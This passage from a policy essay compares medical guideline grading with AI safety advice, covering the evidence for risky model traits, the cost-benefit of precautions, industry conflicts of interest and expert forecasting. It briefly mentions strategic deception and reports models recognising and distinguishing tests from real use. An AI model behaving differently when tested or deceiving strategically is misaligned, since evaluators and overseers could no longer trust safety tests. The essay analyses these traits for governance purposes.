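"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not probability. Uuk and colleagues rated most of the traits as having some evidence, which may be enough for GRADE's exception. A strict rater would accept only strategic deception and could reasonably call the rest speculation. Even good evidence that a model has these traits would not show that it could cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control.

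In GRADE's testosterone example, the evidence that the drug spreads prostate cancer is poor, but everyone knows that prostate cancer kills. With AI, people disagree about whether a catastrophe can happen at all.

The cost of the precaution matters as much. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A precaution then pays for itself if it reduces the chance of disaster by at least this much:

| Cost of the precaution | Reduction needed |
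|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.001 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |

People who disagree widely about the danger could still agree to spend $10 million on a precaution, but not $100 billion. Anyone who counts human extinction as a vast enough loss can justify almost any cost by assuming a tiny probability of it, and nobody has the data to check that probability.

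Critics of the precautionary principle say it fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) replies that such a test can favor precaution, particularly when harm could spread quickly and exponentially. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists still disagree about the threat to human survival, the law could in theory require precautionary regulation. Neither argument removes the need to estimate how large a particular precaution's downsides are.

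The precautions most certain to work are often the ones a panel would most regret recommending if the danger turned out not to be real. Withholding a dangerous model would certainly prevent the harm its release would cause, at least until a competitor released a similar one, but it could be very expensive. An outside evaluation costs much less, but nobody knows whether it prevents any harm.

So the exception supports strong advice to choose the safer of two similar options, such as releasing a model with a safeguard that adds little burden instead of without it. It can also support advice against releasing a model when there is evidence about that specific model and the benefits lost are modest. It does not by itself justify strong advice to stop developing advanced AI. People may still have good arguments for stopping, but these depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

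Navaie offers a partial way around the disagreement by arguing that a safety claim should need stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to expect different evidence for different types of risk, because a loss of control is harder to study than simpler dangers. Under the two proposals together, someone who warns of a catastrophe would need less evidence, and a company that says its model is safe would need more. A skeptic could accept the higher standard for companies without accepting the lower one for warnings, since a company that claims safety should be able to support the claim.

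### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

Many AI experts work for the companies they would advise, or have received funding from them. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or been funded by big technology companies. Medicine has similar conflicts, but outside researchers can often buy a drug and test it, whereas AI companies control much of the data that outsiders would need. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, an AI conference, to lead the search for consensus. He admits that it depends heavily on industry funding, but thinks its existing rules on conflicts of interest show that it can manage the problem.

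In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. About half of the cited research papers were preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. The lower citation rate among businesses counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. But Tran and colleagues didn't measure which comments changed the rules, and companies can also shape the research that everyone else cites.

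AI models also change much faster than medical treatments. Uuk and colleagues published their review in October 2026, but it covers models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, as weakly implausible. Bengio and colleagues had already reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Differing definitions explain part of the conflict, but a panel that relied on the review alone could easily underestimate the problem. AI guidance revised as rarely as heart guidelines would be out of date for most of the time it was in use, so AI panels would need to put an expiry date on each grade.

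Medicine also has thousands of trials against which to check its experts' advice. In US heart guidelines, for example, recommendations based on opinion are less likely to survive a revision than those backed by several trials, and doctors can use this when deciding how much weight to give a recommendation labeled "expert opinion". AI companies have nothing comparable, so the same label on an AI safety recommendation gives them little idea of how often such advice fails.

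AI experts could start building a track record by making predictions that others can check within months. Bengio and colleagues already publish forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Guideline panels would learn more from forecasts about safety practices, such as how many planted flaws an outside evaluator will find.
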